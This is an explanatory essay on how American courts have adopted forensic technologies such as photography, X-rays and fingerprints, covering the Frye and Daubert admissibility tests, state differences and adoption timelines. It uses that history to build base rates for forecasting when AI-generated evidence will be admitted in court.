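# How Fast Courts Have Adopted New Forensic Technologies, and What That Predicts for AI Evidence

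## How a new kind of technical evidence gets into court

Forensic technology consists of technical methods for turning traces and recordings into evidence about a crime, such as fingerprint comparison, DNA profiling, radar speed measurement and breath alcohol testing. American courts have been deciding whether to admit results from such methods for more than a century. Some methods went from police use to routine courtroom use within a few years, while others took decades or were never admitted. Analyses produced by artificial intelligence are now near the start of the same process, so the record of older methods is the natural starting point for forecasting how long they will take.

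A judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury, or whoever else decides the facts, may hear it. The jury then decides the evidence's weight, meaning how much it counts. Much of the history depends on where judges drew the line between the two. A judge who treats doubts about a method as a matter of weight admits the method and leaves the doubts to cross-examination, while one who treats the same doubts as a matter of admissibility may exclude it.

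Courts screen experts more strictly than other witnesses because experts may give opinions, while ordinary witnesses mostly report what they saw. Saks (2023), in *Expert Evidence*, traces the extra screening to long-standing fears that the side paying the expert shapes the testimony and that jurors believe too much of it.

### From a prosecutor's offer to binding precedent

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for federal judges, describes a gun case, United States v. Gissantaner, that illustrates most of the steps by which new technical evidence gets into court. The defendant's felony conviction made it a crime for him to possess a firearm. A gun was found in his roommate's drawer, with DNA from several people on its handle. Prosecutors offered the output of STRmix, a program that works out who could have contributed to such a mixture. It gave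 a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1, meaning that the DNA on the handle was 49 million times more probable if the defendant had contributed to it than if he had not.

A judge scrutinises an offer like this only if the other side objects. Without an objection, a federal judge doesn't have to make findings about reliability, so a technique can be used in many trials before any judge examines it closely. Defence lawyers often have reasons not to challenge an expert. Moenssens and Meagher, in *Fingerprints and the Law*, mention saving time, keeping an impressive curriculum vitae from the jury, and having no dispute about whose fingerprint it is, as in a self-defence case.

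If the defence objects, the judge, not the jury, decides whether to admit the evidence, usually before trial. The judge may rule on written submissions or hold a hearing at which experts testify and are cross-examined. The party offering the evidence must show that it is admissible. In Gissantaner the trial judge found STRmix insufficiently reliable and excluded it. If the judge had admitted it, the expert would have testified at trial, first about training and experience and then about the result, and the jurors could have believed all, some or none of the testimony.

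Prosecutors appealed before trial instead, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed the exclusion in 2021. Its published decisions bind every federal trial court in the circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, so judges there can later admit the same program without starting afresh. They do not bind state courts, even in those four states, or federal courts outside the circuit, though judges elsewhere may find them persuasive. American courts therefore do not all accept a technique at the same time.

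Appellate approval is also a weaker endorsement than it looks. Federal appeals courts decide for themselves whether the trial judge used the right legal test, but they overturn the decision to admit or exclude the evidence only for abuse of discretion. So two judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same technique and both rulings can be upheld. Appeals are an uneven sample of cases, because prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal and a defendant who pleads guilty usually gives up the right to challenge the evidence on appeal.

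Courts can admit a technique by relying on earlier decisions that never evaluated it. In 1999 the Kentucky Supreme Court upheld microscopic hair comparison because five earlier Kentucky decisions had admitted it, and the judges assumed that those decisions had found the method generally accepted. Saks read the five cases, from the 1950s and 1970s, and found no analysis of admissibility in any of them. No Kentucky court had cited the general acceptance test until 1983.

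### The tests, from the marketplace to Daubert

Before 1923, judges asked whether the subject lay beyond an ordinary juror's knowledge and whether the witness was qualified. *The Disappointing History of Science in the Courtroom* (Hilbert, 2019) explains that courts answered the second question largely by looking at the market, presuming that someone who could make a living by selling the knowledge was expert enough to testify. This marketplace test saved judges from having to assess the knowledge itself. But people also pay for unsound knowledge, such as astrology, and the test is little help with a technique too new to have customers.

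James Alphonso Frye stood trial for murder in Washington in 1922. His lawyers wanted to call William Moulton Marston, a lawyer and psychologist who claimed to detect lies from changes in systolic blood pressure. The trial judge refused to let him testify, and in 1923 the appeals court agreed in a 669-word opinion (Lepore 2015, *On Evidence*). The court held that a novel scientific principle must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". It found that Marston's test had not met this standard, and most courts have excluded lie detector evidence ever since.

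The Frye test made admission depend on whether the scientific community accepted a technique, rather than whether customers paid for it. In principle the judge only has to count the experts who accept the technique, but it is hard to decide which experts to count. When prosecutors offered voiceprints, which purport to identify a speaker from a recording, some judges consulted only practising voiceprint examiners, and others also heard from acoustical engineers, linguists and statisticians. Saks reports that every court in the first group admitted the evidence and every court in the second excluded it.

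Courts rarely cited Frye for most of the seventy years after 1923, according to Saks's citation counts, although the Supreme Court later called general acceptance the dominant standard of that period. No other court cited Frye for a decade. Eight federal and five state cases cited it in its first quarter-century, and 54 federal and 29 state cases did in its second. After the Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975, courts began to use it about as often each year as they had in its first fifty years combined. Lepore cites a separate count of more than six hundred citations between 1932 and 1988. If the two counts are comparable, over five hundred of those came after 1973. For decades, courts applied the rule almost exclusively in criminal cases, according to Bernstein's *Frye, Frye, Again* (2001). Judge Van Orsdel, who wrote the Frye decision, also seems to have made little of the rule.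 On the same day, he upheld firearms identification, then a new and untested technique, without mentioning general acceptance.

Contrary to the usual account, the older forensic techniques became established in court largely without the Frye test. Courts seldom cited Frye before the 1970s, and by then they had been admitting fingerprints and firearms identification for decades. *Daubert's Failure* (Bloomberg Law, 2013) dates the first admission of fingerprints in an American court to 1911, twelve years before the Frye test existed. When judges did take up the test, they applied it only to "novel" science, and the established techniques remained admissible. DNA evidence, by contrast, had been the subject of hundreds of Frye hearings in more than forty states by 1991, according to the National Research Council's *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992).

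The 1975 text of Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence required only that specialised knowledge would "assist the trier of fact" and that the witness was qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. It did not mention general acceptance, which the Frye test required, and for eighteen years courts disagreed about whether that test had survived.

The answer came in a civil suit over Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug that the plaintiffs blamed for birth defects. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals Inc* (1993), the justices held that the Federal Rules, and not Frye, set the standard in federal trials. The trial judge became a gatekeeper who must assess reliability directly, with the help of five factors:

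- whether anyone can test the technique, or has tested it
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people carry it out
- how far the relevant scientists accept it

No single Daubert factor is decisive, and courts may consider others. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected in 1993 that screening scientific evidence this way would require judges to become "amateur scientists". In the STRmix case, the appeals court considered all five factors, citing trials on laboratory-made DNA mixtures, more than fifty peer-reviewed articles, a 99.1% success rate at excluding people whose DNA was not in the mixture, standards from a national association of forensic laboratories, and use by the FBI.

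In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), the Supreme Court let judges exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), which concerned an engineer who blamed a burst tyre on a defect, it extended judges' duty to check reliability to all expert testimony, including testimony based on experience, so prosecutors can no longer avoid the test by calling a technique a craft. A 2000 amendment to Rule 702 then required that testimony rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case.

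Many judges went on treating the first and last of these requirements as matters of weight. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body that drafts changes to the federal rules, gives this as a reason for the latest amendment. Since 1 December 2023, the party offering an expert must show the court that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets each requirement. The Supreme Court had already applied this standard of proof to such questions, but it is now in the text of the rule. The amendment also targets overstatement, as when a phone-location expert names a precise spot although the technology can only place a phone in a general area. Some questions are still matters of weight. For example, if an expert has read enough studies to support an opinion, the other side can raise the unread ones on cross-examination. The rule's text doesn't show how strictly judges apply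 it to prosecution evidence.

### Which test state courts use

State courts try most crimes, and each state chooses its own test for admitting expert testimony. The most complete current list is Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Admissibility of Expert Testimony in All 50 States* (2018), last updated on 18 March 2026. It lists seven states as following Frye, but its New Jersey entry looks out of date because that state's supreme court adopted the Daubert factors for civil cases in 2018 and took a similar approach to criminal cases in 2023. With that correction, the fifty states divide roughly as follows.

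| Test | States |
|---|---|
| Daubert | 24 |
| A variant or close relative of Daubert | 12 |
| The state's own reliability or helpfulness test | 6 |
| A mixture of Frye and Daubert, or a Frye-like test | 2 (Iowa, Utah) |
| Frye | 6 (California, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania, Washington) |

Another reader might move a few states between the middle rows. The bottom row is more certain, and although it contains only six states, nearly three in ten Americans live in them. States with the same label can also apply different rules. Arkansas and Montana, for example, apply Daubert only to novel scientific evidence, so an old technique may never be tested under it there.

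States also change tests, so evidence accepted under one test may not be accepted under the next. Florida's supreme court restored Frye in October 2018 and adopted Daubert seven months later. Maryland switched to Daubert in 2020. Crowell & Moring's *Maryland Joins "Supermajority" of States Adopting Daubert Standard* quotes the state's high court as saying that the move could reopen scientific questions "long considered settled".

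### Ways around a reliability hearing

A technique can affect criminal cases without any court examining whether it works. One way is judicial notice, in which a court accepts a fact as beyond reasonable dispute without requiring proof. The evidence scholar Charles McCormick thought general scientific acceptance should be a condition for noticing a scientific fact, but not for admitting an expert's opinion. In 1992 the National Research Council thought judges could safely notice that no two people except identical twins share the same DNA, but it would not have extended judicial notice to the databases that laboratories used to calculate the odds of a chance match. Judicial notice usually covers a principle and leaves open whether a laboratory or operator got a particular result right.

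Legislatures can also decide by statute whether evidence is admissible. Maryland passed a law making DNA evidence admissible in 1989. That November, the Minnesota Supreme Court became the first appellate court to reject DNA results from a forensic laboratory, and it restricted the use of population statistics before juries. A new Minnesota statute, which the court had not considered, required judges to admit those statistics. A legislature can settle admissibility in one session, while courts might take years, and it does not have to weigh error rates first.

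Police can use a result purely as an investigative lead. If a database search produces a name, and officers then find a witness or a stolen phone, prosecutors may offer the witness and the phone as evidence and leave out the search. Rule 702 governs expert testimony, so it doesn't apply when no expert testifies about the search. A technique can therefore spread through police departments for years with almost no case law on it.

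Some proceedings have looser evidence rules. The federal rules, apart from those on privilege, do not apply to sentencing, bail, grand juries or applications for search warrants, so judges there can consider material that a jury might never hear. Barefoot v. Estelle (1983), a Texas capital case that Hilbert recounts, shows what can follow. At the sentencing stage, a psychiatrist who had never examined the defendant put the chance of future violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". The Supreme Court allowed the testimony despite evidence that two out of three such long-term predictions were wrong. It treated reliability as a question of weight, trusting the adversary process to sort good opinions from bad.

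Machine output might also be presented without an expert, by a technician who can operate the system but does not know how it works. Rule 702 does not clearly cover that case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted a new Rule 707 to cover it, but in May 2026 held the draft back for further study.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a chosen set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. For example, a friend opening a restaurant might put its chance of lasting five years at 90%. If only 50 of the last 100 restaurants to open in the same city lasted that long, the base rate of survival is 50%, and a sensible forecast starts there and adjusts for what is special about this restaurant. Most of the owners who failed also had a good cook and a plan. The main reason to start with the base rate is that it already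 includes the effects of problems nobody planned for, such as burst pipes and rent rises.

People can easily make the same mistake with courtroom technology. Supporters of a new method can nearly always describe its validation in encouraging detail, as voiceprint examiners could. Counting how earlier methods fared gives a starting estimate that does not depend on how persuasive that description is.

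Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Restaurants run by first-time owners on the same street would match the friend's restaurant more closely, but there might be only four of them. For AI analyses, the widest class is every forensic technique that prosecutors have ever offered, including fingerprints, which American courts admitted without a reliability test. A narrower class, limited to techniques that had to pass a Frye or Daubert hearing, is closer to the present situation but contains far fewer cases.

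## Choosing the start and end points to measure between

A forecaster who has chosen a set of past techniques still has to decide which events mark the start and end of adoption. Depending on that choice, the time courts took to accept photographs could be anything from about eight years to 66, even within the United States alone. Two people who disagree about how slow courts are may be measuring between different events.

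### Two starts and four ends

Six milestones cover most of what a forecaster needs. The first two in the table are possible start points, and the other four are possible end points.

| Milestone | What happened | Forecast question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| First publication | Someone published a workable method | When will a technique that now exists only in research papers reach court? |
| First use | Police, a laboratory or another public agency began using it regularly | When will a tool already in use produce trial evidence? |
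| First admission | A trial court let a result in as evidence | Will any judge admit this by a given year? |
| First appellate approval | A higher court published a decision holding the technique admissible | When will lawyers have a precedent to cite? |
| Routine admission | Most jurisdictions came to admit it without a hearing on its validity | When will it be ordinary evidence in an ordinary case? |
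| First serious later restriction | A court, legislature or rule-making body cut back a technique that courts had been admitting | Will the evidence still be admissible some years after its approval? |

First publication is often the easiest start point to date, but a lag measured from it includes the years inventors spend making a method practical, when judges have little to rule on. Early photographs, for example, needed strong light, a long exposure and a still subject. *Ocular Proof* (Carter, 2010) gives this as a reason why photography reached the courtroom later than the police station. Measuring from first use leaves out most of that development time, so it is better for AI tools that police already have. First use can still be too early a start, because police may use a technique for years only as a source of leads.

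One possible end point is first admission, which takes only one willing judge, and sometimes only an opponent who doesn't object. It usually comes early and is a poor guide to what the next judge will do. First appellate approval suits a forecast that must later be marked right or wrong, because anyone can look up the decision. Routine admission matters most to the people who would use the evidence or face it, but no court announces it, so its date is always an estimate. Later restrictions need a separate column because measuring only the time to approval would imply that approval is permanent.

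### Photography from 1839 to 1905

The daguerreotype, Louis Daguerre's process for fixing an image on a plate, became public in France in 1839. The start point could instead be 1835, because the English inventor William Henry Fox Talbot said he had photographed his own house that year. Paris police had daguerreotypes of criminals in their files by 1841, and by the end of the 1840s American and British prisons were photographing inmates.

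The earliest American case Carter mentions is *United States v. Fossat* (1857), which later courts did not cite as a precedent. The usual starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Luco et al. v. United States* (1859), a dispute over about 270,000 acres in California. The claimants relied on a grant supposedly signed in 1845 by Pio Pico, the last Mexican governor, and the government said it was a forgery. A photographer named Vance supplied photographs of original documents, genuine seals and Pico's signatures. The justices used them to compare the signatures and agreed that the grant was forged. The claimants' lawyers attacked the handwriting experts but not the photographs, so the court never had to decide whether photographs were admissible.

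The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court did rule on the admissibility of photographs a year after *Luco*, in *Marcy v. Barnes* (1860). A lender had sued on a promissory note, and Moses Barnes, one of the supposed signers, said his signature was fraudulent. A photographer had made enlarged copies of the disputed signature and of genuine ones for the jury to compare. The judges held that the copies were admissible with preliminary proof of their accuracy, and compared using them to looking through a magnifying glass. The date of *Marcy* is therefore a better choice than that of *Luco* for first appellate approval, although *Luco* came from a more important court.

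Judicial notice of photography came in a Pennsylvania murder case, *Udderzook v. Commonwealth* (1874). Winfield Goss had insured his life for $25,000, and a body was found in the ruins of his burnt shop. Prosecutors said that Goss had gone into hiding as "A. C. Wilson", and that his brother-in-law and accomplice, William Udderzook, later murdered him. They showed a photograph of Goss to a witness who had known only Wilson. No expert testified that photography was reliable. The state's supreme court said that the process had become so common that it could not refuse to take notice of it as a proper way of producing likenesses. Alabama's supreme court took the same view in 1875, holding that a trial court had wrongly excluded a photograph.

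Routine admission is harder to date. Photographs have often appeared in American trials since the 1880s, according to the University of Virginia's *Photographic Evidence*. Kenner wrote in *Photographs as Evidence* (1905) that the law reports of every state contained cases in which photographs were used to explain testimony. The true date is probably closer to the 1880s than to 1905, because reported appeals lag behind everyday practice.

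The first restriction came before either date, in 1877, when the Texas Supreme Court in Eborn v. Zimpelman treated photographs of disputed documents as secondary evidence, which a party could use only if the originals were unavailable. That limit was narrow, but during the 1880s, as judges learned more about retouched and staged pictures, courts more generally settled on a rule that a witness must vouch for a photograph before the jury can see it.

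The next table gives the lag in years between each pair of milestones. It has two columns for first use because a forecaster might start from the Paris police in 1841 or from American prisons, which had begun by about 1849. Judicial notice has its own row because it is easy to mistake for routine admission.

| End point | Date | From first publication, 1839 | From first use in Paris, 1841 | From first use in the US, about 1849 |
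|---|---|---|---|---|
| First admission | 1857 at the latest | 18 | 16 | 8 |
| First appellate approval | 1860 | 21 | 19 | 11 |
| First judicial notice | 1874 | 35 | 33 | 25 |
| First serious later restriction | 1877 | 38 | 36 | 28 |
| Routine admission, early estimate | 1880 | 41 | 39 | 31 |
| Routine admission, late estimate | 1905 | 66 | 64 | 56 |

The choice of end point affects the result far more than the choice of start point. Moving the start from 1839 to 1849 shortens every interval by ten years, while moving the end from first admission to the late estimate of routine admission adds 48 years.

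A forecaster can also measure from one end point to another, which is the better method once a technique is already in court. Photographs took about three years to get from first known admission to first appellate approval in 1860, and then at least twenty more to become routine. The states did not all follow the 1860 decision within a few years. These figures cover one nineteenth-century technique, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence of how fast a modern court would move.

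### Common mistakes in dating

Law reports consist mostly of appeals, so they miss trials in which nobody objected to the evidence. Carter thinks a few lower courts may have admitted photographs in the 1840s and 1850s without leaving any trace in case law. Apart from one 1852 report about French courts, neither legal nor photographic journals mentioned photographs in court until the late 1860s. Other archives sometimes contain cases that a search of appellate decisions would be unlikely to find. Military Images (2015) describes the 1865 court-martial of William Gemmill, who had ignored a draft notice addressed to "William Gamble". Gemmill produced a small portrait from his brother-in-law's album to show who he was, but the court convicted him.

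A gap of this kind is often visible in the earliest appeal, which will refer to a trial held well before it. In the California land case, *Luco et al. v. United States*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its June term of 1858, more than a year before the Supreme Court did. A date for first admission is therefore only the latest possible date, and the real lag may be shorter.

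People also mistake the first case for the norm. Lawyers kept arguing about photographs for years after Luco, which is good evidence that this supposed landmark did not settle the matter. In a fight over Sylvia Ann Howland's will, which Carter dates to 1865, one side's lawyer dismissed photographs as "hearsay of the sun". *The Legal Relations of Photographs* (J. A. J., 1869) devoted much of its length to whether a photograph was hearsay or original evidence. It firmly concluded that a photograph was original evidence, but did not mention either Luco or Marcy. In 1871 New York's highest court let prosecutors use photographs of two drowned people, but called them "competent, although slight, evidence". Even in 1874, the headline of The New York Times' *The Udderzook Case* announced that a court had declared it proper to use a photograph in a murder trial.

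An adoption date is hard to interpret without knowing the place, because one state's ruling is a poor guide to the rest of the country. The Texas judges cited Udderzook in 1877 but were more sceptical than the Pennsylvania court had been. Kenner describes two lawsuits over deaths at railway crossings in which the photographs were taken after the leaves had fallen. Connecticut's court admitted the pictures and left the difference to be explained. The Illinois court rejected them because the main issue was whether anything had blocked the view of the train, and an amateur had taken the pictures two months later. Countries differed even more. English courts were using photographs by 1861, but Carter finds no reported Canadian challenges until the early twentieth century.

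A new version of a technique may have to win acceptance in court again. Newspapers reported the discovery of X-rays in January 1896, and Keller notes that people immediately classed the images as photographs, without dispute. But the Illinois Supreme Court required preliminary proof that an X-ray image was accurate, which it accepted from the expert who had made the image. Ordinary photographs needed less proof. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania (1909), citing Udderzook, accepted a wife's identification of her husband's picture because she knew both him and the photograph. X-ray images still won acceptance much faster than ordinary photographs had. Courts in many states had admitted them by 1905, nine years after the discovery, whereas ordinary photographs had taken about two decades to win their first appellate approval. The equivalent for AI would be a new or heavily retrained program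 that does the same job as one judges have already approved. If judges ask for fresh proof that the new program works, it needs its own timeline.

Finally, a court's decision to admit a technique does not show that the technique is valid. Wharton, in *A Treatise on the Law of Homicide in the United States* (1875), warned that photographs often failed completely as likenesses, especially photographs of the dead, and that pictures of scenery were even less reliable. In the same passage, he called a fairly taken photograph "clearly admissible" and left its accuracy to the jury. The Illinois court treated X-rays similarly. A passenger had offered an X-ray to prove that a tram collision had displaced his heart, and the tram company's expert called the picture nearly worthless. The judges said that this criticism would not have justified excluding it.

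The early approvals also came in cases where little depended on the photographs. The Supreme Court gave ten reasons for rejecting the California grant, and the photographic comparison was part of one. In Udderzook, letters, a ring and other evidence identified Goss without the picture. Judges who could reach the same verdict without the photographs had little reason to examine the technique closely. An opinion that relies on a method's familiarity and reports no tests on samples whose true answer is known should count only as a date of admission.

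### The recording sheet

A recording sheet makes these choices explicit. It has a row for each technique, a column for each milestone, and a last column for who offered the evidence and how it entered. The rows for photographs and X-rays are filled in below.

| Technique | First publication | First use | First admission | First appellate approval | Routine admission | First serious later restriction | Offered by, and route |
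|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1839, France | 1841, Paris; about 1849, US | By 1857, US | 1860, Massachusetts | 1880s; by 1905 at the latest | 1877, Texas, for copies of documents | At first the government and a civil plaintiff, later prosecutors too; through a witness, with judicial notice in some states |
| X-ray images | By January 1896 | Unknown | By 1905, US | By 1905, US | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly injured plaintiffs; through the expert who made the image |

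The last column matters because the same technique can meet little resistance by one route and a lot by another. Courts admitted photographs largely as an aid to a witness's testimony. *The Similitude of the Wound* (Siegel, 2011) explains that by the end of the nineteenth century, courts formally classed photographs with maps and diagrams, even though jurors often treated them as proof in their own right. That classification let judges admit a new technology under an old rule and gave them a precedent for later techniques, including fingerprints. In the first American appeal over fingerprint evidence, the court reasoned from photography.

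Who offered the evidence also affects the start point. Courts first approved photographs in a land claim and a debt case, so someone who searched only criminal appeals would start the record about a decade late.

To keep the rows comparable, the table gives a place for every date, and "by" means the milestone was reached no later than that date. If the evidence supports two dates, the table gives both. A new version of a technique gets its own row if courts required new proof for it. If a technique has never reached a milestone, the entry is "not by 2026" rather than blank, because leaving failures out of a base rate would make courts look quicker to accept new evidence than they were.

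## Fingerprints

Fingerprint comparison relies on the patterns of raised ridges on the fingertips. A finger that touches a smooth surface leaves a mark called a latent print, which is often smudged or incomplete, and often invisible until someone dusts it with powder. An examiner compares the latent print with a clear print from a known person and judges whether the same finger made both. American agencies began using fingerprints in 1902, and the first American appellate court to consider them as evidence approved them in 1911. The first hearing on their reliability under the Daubert test took place in 1999.

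### From Faulds's letter to American prisons

In October 1880 the journal *Nature* printed a letter from Henry Faulds, a Scottish medical missionary in Tokyo, who proposed using fingerprints to identify criminals. He had already used greasy marks on a glass to find out who was drinking some spirits, and sooty marks on a white wall to help clear a suspect. William Herschel, a British administrator in Bengal, had been taking handprints on contracts since 1858. But he had published nothing about them before 1880, according to *Admissibility of Fingerprint Evidence and Constitutional Objections to Fingerprinting* (Moenssens, 1963), so Faulds's letter is the better marker of first publication. Francis Galton's *Finger Prints* (1892), the first book on the subject, argued that prints are unique and permanent, and named the details that examiners compare, such as the points where a ridge ends or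 forks.

Police use began slightly before the book. Juan Vucetich, a police statistician in La Plata, Argentina, started recording criminals' prints in 1891. In *History*, Barnes describes a murder case from the following year, in which Francisca Rojas accused a man named Velasquez of killing her two children. An inspector trained by Vucetich found a bloody thumbprint on a door, removed that section, and matched the print to Rojas herself, who then confessed. Moenssens could find no detailed report of how Argentine courts used such evidence, so the case helps date police use of fingerprints but not their admission in court.

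By 1894 police in Bengal were fingerprinting every newly arrested criminal, and in 1897 the government of India made fingerprints its only method of identifying prisoners. Soon afterward, Kangali Charan, a former servant with a conviction for theft, was tried for murdering a tea-garden manager and robbing his safe. Police had matched his right thumb to a brown smudge left on a calendar during the crime. The court convicted him of theft but not of murder, because nobody had seen the killing, and the appeal judges upheld the verdict. Barnes dates the case to 1898, and Moenssens puts the indictment in 1897. In 1899 a statute made expert opinion on finger impressions admissible throughout British India.

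Scotland Yard adopted the Indian system of classifying fingerprints in 1901, and an English court convicted a burglar on fingerprint evidence in 1902. The first English murder trial with such evidence was the Stratton brothers' trial in 1905, where an inspector testified to eleven matching characteristics in a thumbprint on a cash box. In 1909 England's Court of Criminal Appeal upheld a conviction in which fingerprints were the only evidence of identity.

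In the United States, the New York Civil Service Commission began fingerprinting job applicants in 1902 to stop impostors from taking the tests for them. New York State began fingerprinting criminals in 1903, and the federal prison at Leavenworth, Kansas, followed in October 1904. John Ferrier, a Scotland Yard inspector who ran a booth at the 1904 World's Fair in St Louis, stayed on and provided much of the early training.

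The next table shows the number of calendar years from each possible starting date to *People v. Jennings*, the December 1911 Illinois decision in which an American appellate court first approved fingerprint evidence.

| Start | Year | Years to *Jennings* |
|---|---|---|
| Faulds's letter | 1880 | 31 |
| Police records in Argentina | 1891 | 20 |
| Galton's book | 1892 | 19 |
| Fingerprints become India's only method | 1897 | 14 |
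| Scotland Yard adopts the system | 1901 | 10 |
| First English conviction | 1902 | 9 |
| New York civil service | 1902 | 9 |
| New York State criminal records | 1903 | 8 |
| Leavenworth prison | 1904 | 7 |
| English murder conviction | 1905 | 6 |

The relevant lag for a tool that American agencies already use is seven to nine years. The lag in England was similar, at eight years from Scotland Yard's adoption of fingerprinting to the 1909 appeal.

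The first admission of fingerprint evidence in the United States is harder to date. Moenssens gives 1906, when New York police mailed a hotel thief's thumbprint to London and Scotland Yard identified him as a wanted man. But that print only established who the prisoner was, and did not place him at a crime scene. The Jennings trial of 1910 is a safer date, although the court did not enter judgment until February 1911. In a New York trial in 1911, detective Joseph Faurot fingerprinted the jurors, left the room while one of them touched a pane of glass, and then identified the juror. The defendant, Charles Crispi, changed his plea to guilty.

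### People v. Jennings

Shortly after two in the morning on 19 September 1910, Clarence Hiller met an intruder at the top of the stairs in his Chicago house. They fought, and the intruder shot him dead. Painters had finished the back porch only the Saturday before. Police found four fingerprints from a left hand in the fresh paint on its railing, beside the kitchen window the killer had entered through. They removed the railing and photographed the prints. Thomas Jennings, who was on parole for burglary, had given his fingerprints at the state penitentiary that March.

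Four witnesses told the jury that Jennings had made the marks:

- William Evans, who had worked in the Chicago police identification bureau for about a year, found fourteen points of agreement on the forefinger and eleven on the second finger.
- Edward Foster, of the Dominion Police in Ottawa, also found fourteen on the forefinger. He had learned the method in St Louis in 1904 from a Scotland Yard man.
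- Mary Holland had studied at Scotland Yard and had set up a fingerprint bureau for the federal government.
- Michael Evans had spent 27 years in the Chicago bureau, which had used fingerprints since January 1905.

All four came from identification work, and the defence called no fingerprint expert of its own to answer them.

On appeal, Jennings's lawyers argued that fingerprint evidence was unknown to the common law and that no Illinois statute allowed it. They also said that the jury did not need experts, that some of these experts were unqualified, and that the experts should have offered the match as opinion, not as fact. They did not dispute the accuracy of the photographs or the enlargements.

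In *People v. Jennings* (1911), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected every objection to fingerprint evidence. It cited the English appeal of 1909 and published authorities including two encyclopaedias, a manual of criminal investigation and a book on disputed documents. The judges noted that courts had once doubted photographs but now admitted them without question, along with X-rays and microscope evidence. They saw no reason to exclude fingerprints if a witness could identify a person by voice or general appearance. They held that the method was in "such general and common use" that courts had to take judicial notice of it. The court left the weight of the evidence to the jury and allowed experts to state a match positively.

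The opinion contains no error rate. The closest it comes is a statement from the reference works that England had used the system since 1891 in thousands of cases without a mistake. Scotland Yard did not adopt the system until 1901, and the judges did not ask how anyone would have noticed a mistake.

They also had plenty of other evidence. Within minutes of the shooting, officers had stopped Jennings less than a mile away. He was bleeding and carrying a loaded revolver, and his cartridges matched three that the killer had dropped in the hallway. When the judges listed the circumstances that must have convinced the jury, they left out the fingerprints. Illinois hanged Jennings in February 1912.

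### How other courts followed

New Jersey's highest court approved fingerprint testimony in 1914, in a murder case with bloody prints on a hatchet. New York's followed in 1915, reasoning that police in the world's larger cities used the method and that the defence had been able to cross-examine the expert at length. By 1928 the Vermont court was treating the reliability of fingerprints as something that "does not have to be proved".

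Lupton (2021) writes in *Illinois Supreme Court History* that all state courts had followed *Jennings* by the end of the 1920s. Moenssens's two lists of cases, one on admissibility and one on judicial notice, together cover 32 states and support a slower spread. The table places each state by its earliest listed decision.

| Decade | States | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1910s | Illinois, New Jersey, New York, Nevada, Texas | 5 |
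| 1920s | Arizona, Pennsylvania, Iowa, Idaho, Arkansas, Connecticut, Michigan, Washington, Vermont, California, Mississippi | 16 |
| 1930s | Florida, Oklahoma, North Carolina, West Virginia, New Mexico, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Missouri | 24 |
| 1940s | Georgia, Maryland, Wisconsin, Ohio | 28 |
| 1950s | Alabama, Wyoming, Kansas, Louisiana | 32 |

Half of these states had a ruling by 1929, eighteen years after *Jennings*. Adoption was probably faster than this suggests, because Moenssens did not always list a state's first case, and trial judges may have admitted prints for years before anyone appealed. Courts were probably admitting fingerprints routinely by about 1930. State courts had therefore largely settled whether to admit fingerprints before the FBI began using them to investigate crimes in 1933.

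Later courts added little analysis of their own. Jennifer Mnookin, a scholar of evidence law, argued in *Fingerprints* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that they relied on *Jennings* and on each other, and that each approval made the next easier. Some early opinions, including one from Nevada and one from Oklahoma, cited *Pudd'nhead Wilson*, Mark Twain's novel about a lawyer who solves a murder with fingerprints (*Toward a More Critical Application of Daubert in Criminal Cases*, Bloomberg Law).

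The Nevada case, *State v. Kuhl* (1918), extended the method to palms. The killer of a mail stage driver had left a bloody palm print on an envelope from one of the sacks. The judges reasoned that palm prints had the same physiological basis as fingerprints because the ridges run continuously over the whole hand. Bare feet followed in 1938, when the Massachusetts court approved the identification of a sole print on a murdered person's bathroom floor. The state police fingerprint expert had too little experience with feet, so prosecutors had to bring in specialists. Both courts accepted the new use because it rested on a principle they already trusted, and neither required measurements of how often examiners made errors with palm or sole prints.

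### Challenges under Daubert

For most of the twentieth century, defence lawyers had little hope of reopening the question of whether fingerprint evidence was admissible. The Frye test applied to novel techniques and required general acceptance in the relevant field, and fingerprint examiners accepted fingerprinting. Under Daubert, a long history of use was no longer enough on its own to defeat a challenge, and lawyers had learned what to ask from the disputes over DNA in the 1990s.

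The first serious challenge came in *United States v. Mitchell*, in which a federal judge in Pennsylvania held a five-day hearing in 1999. The defence attacked the standard procedure, ACE-V, in which one examiner analyses, compares and evaluates the prints and a second verifies the result. The judge found that fingerprint evidence satisfied every Daubert factor. He also took judicial notice that even small areas of ridged skin are unique.

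The Third Circuit upheld the admission in April 2004 but found the case for it weaker than the trial judge had. On testing, it relied on an FBI computer comparison of 50,000 prints with another 50,000, which had found no two fingers alike, and on a survey in which no state bureau reported ever seeing such a pair. The computer comparison is good evidence that clear prints differ, but weak evidence about how often a person misjudges a smudged one. The appeal judges considered verification by a colleague an imperfect form of peer review and counted the lack of detailed standards against admission. On error rates, they reasoned that if the government's experts knew of no significant false matches, it was fair to expect the defence to produce some. They also held that the trial judge should not have taken judicial notice about small areas of skin, because the five days of testimony needed to establish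 the fact showed that it was open to dispute.

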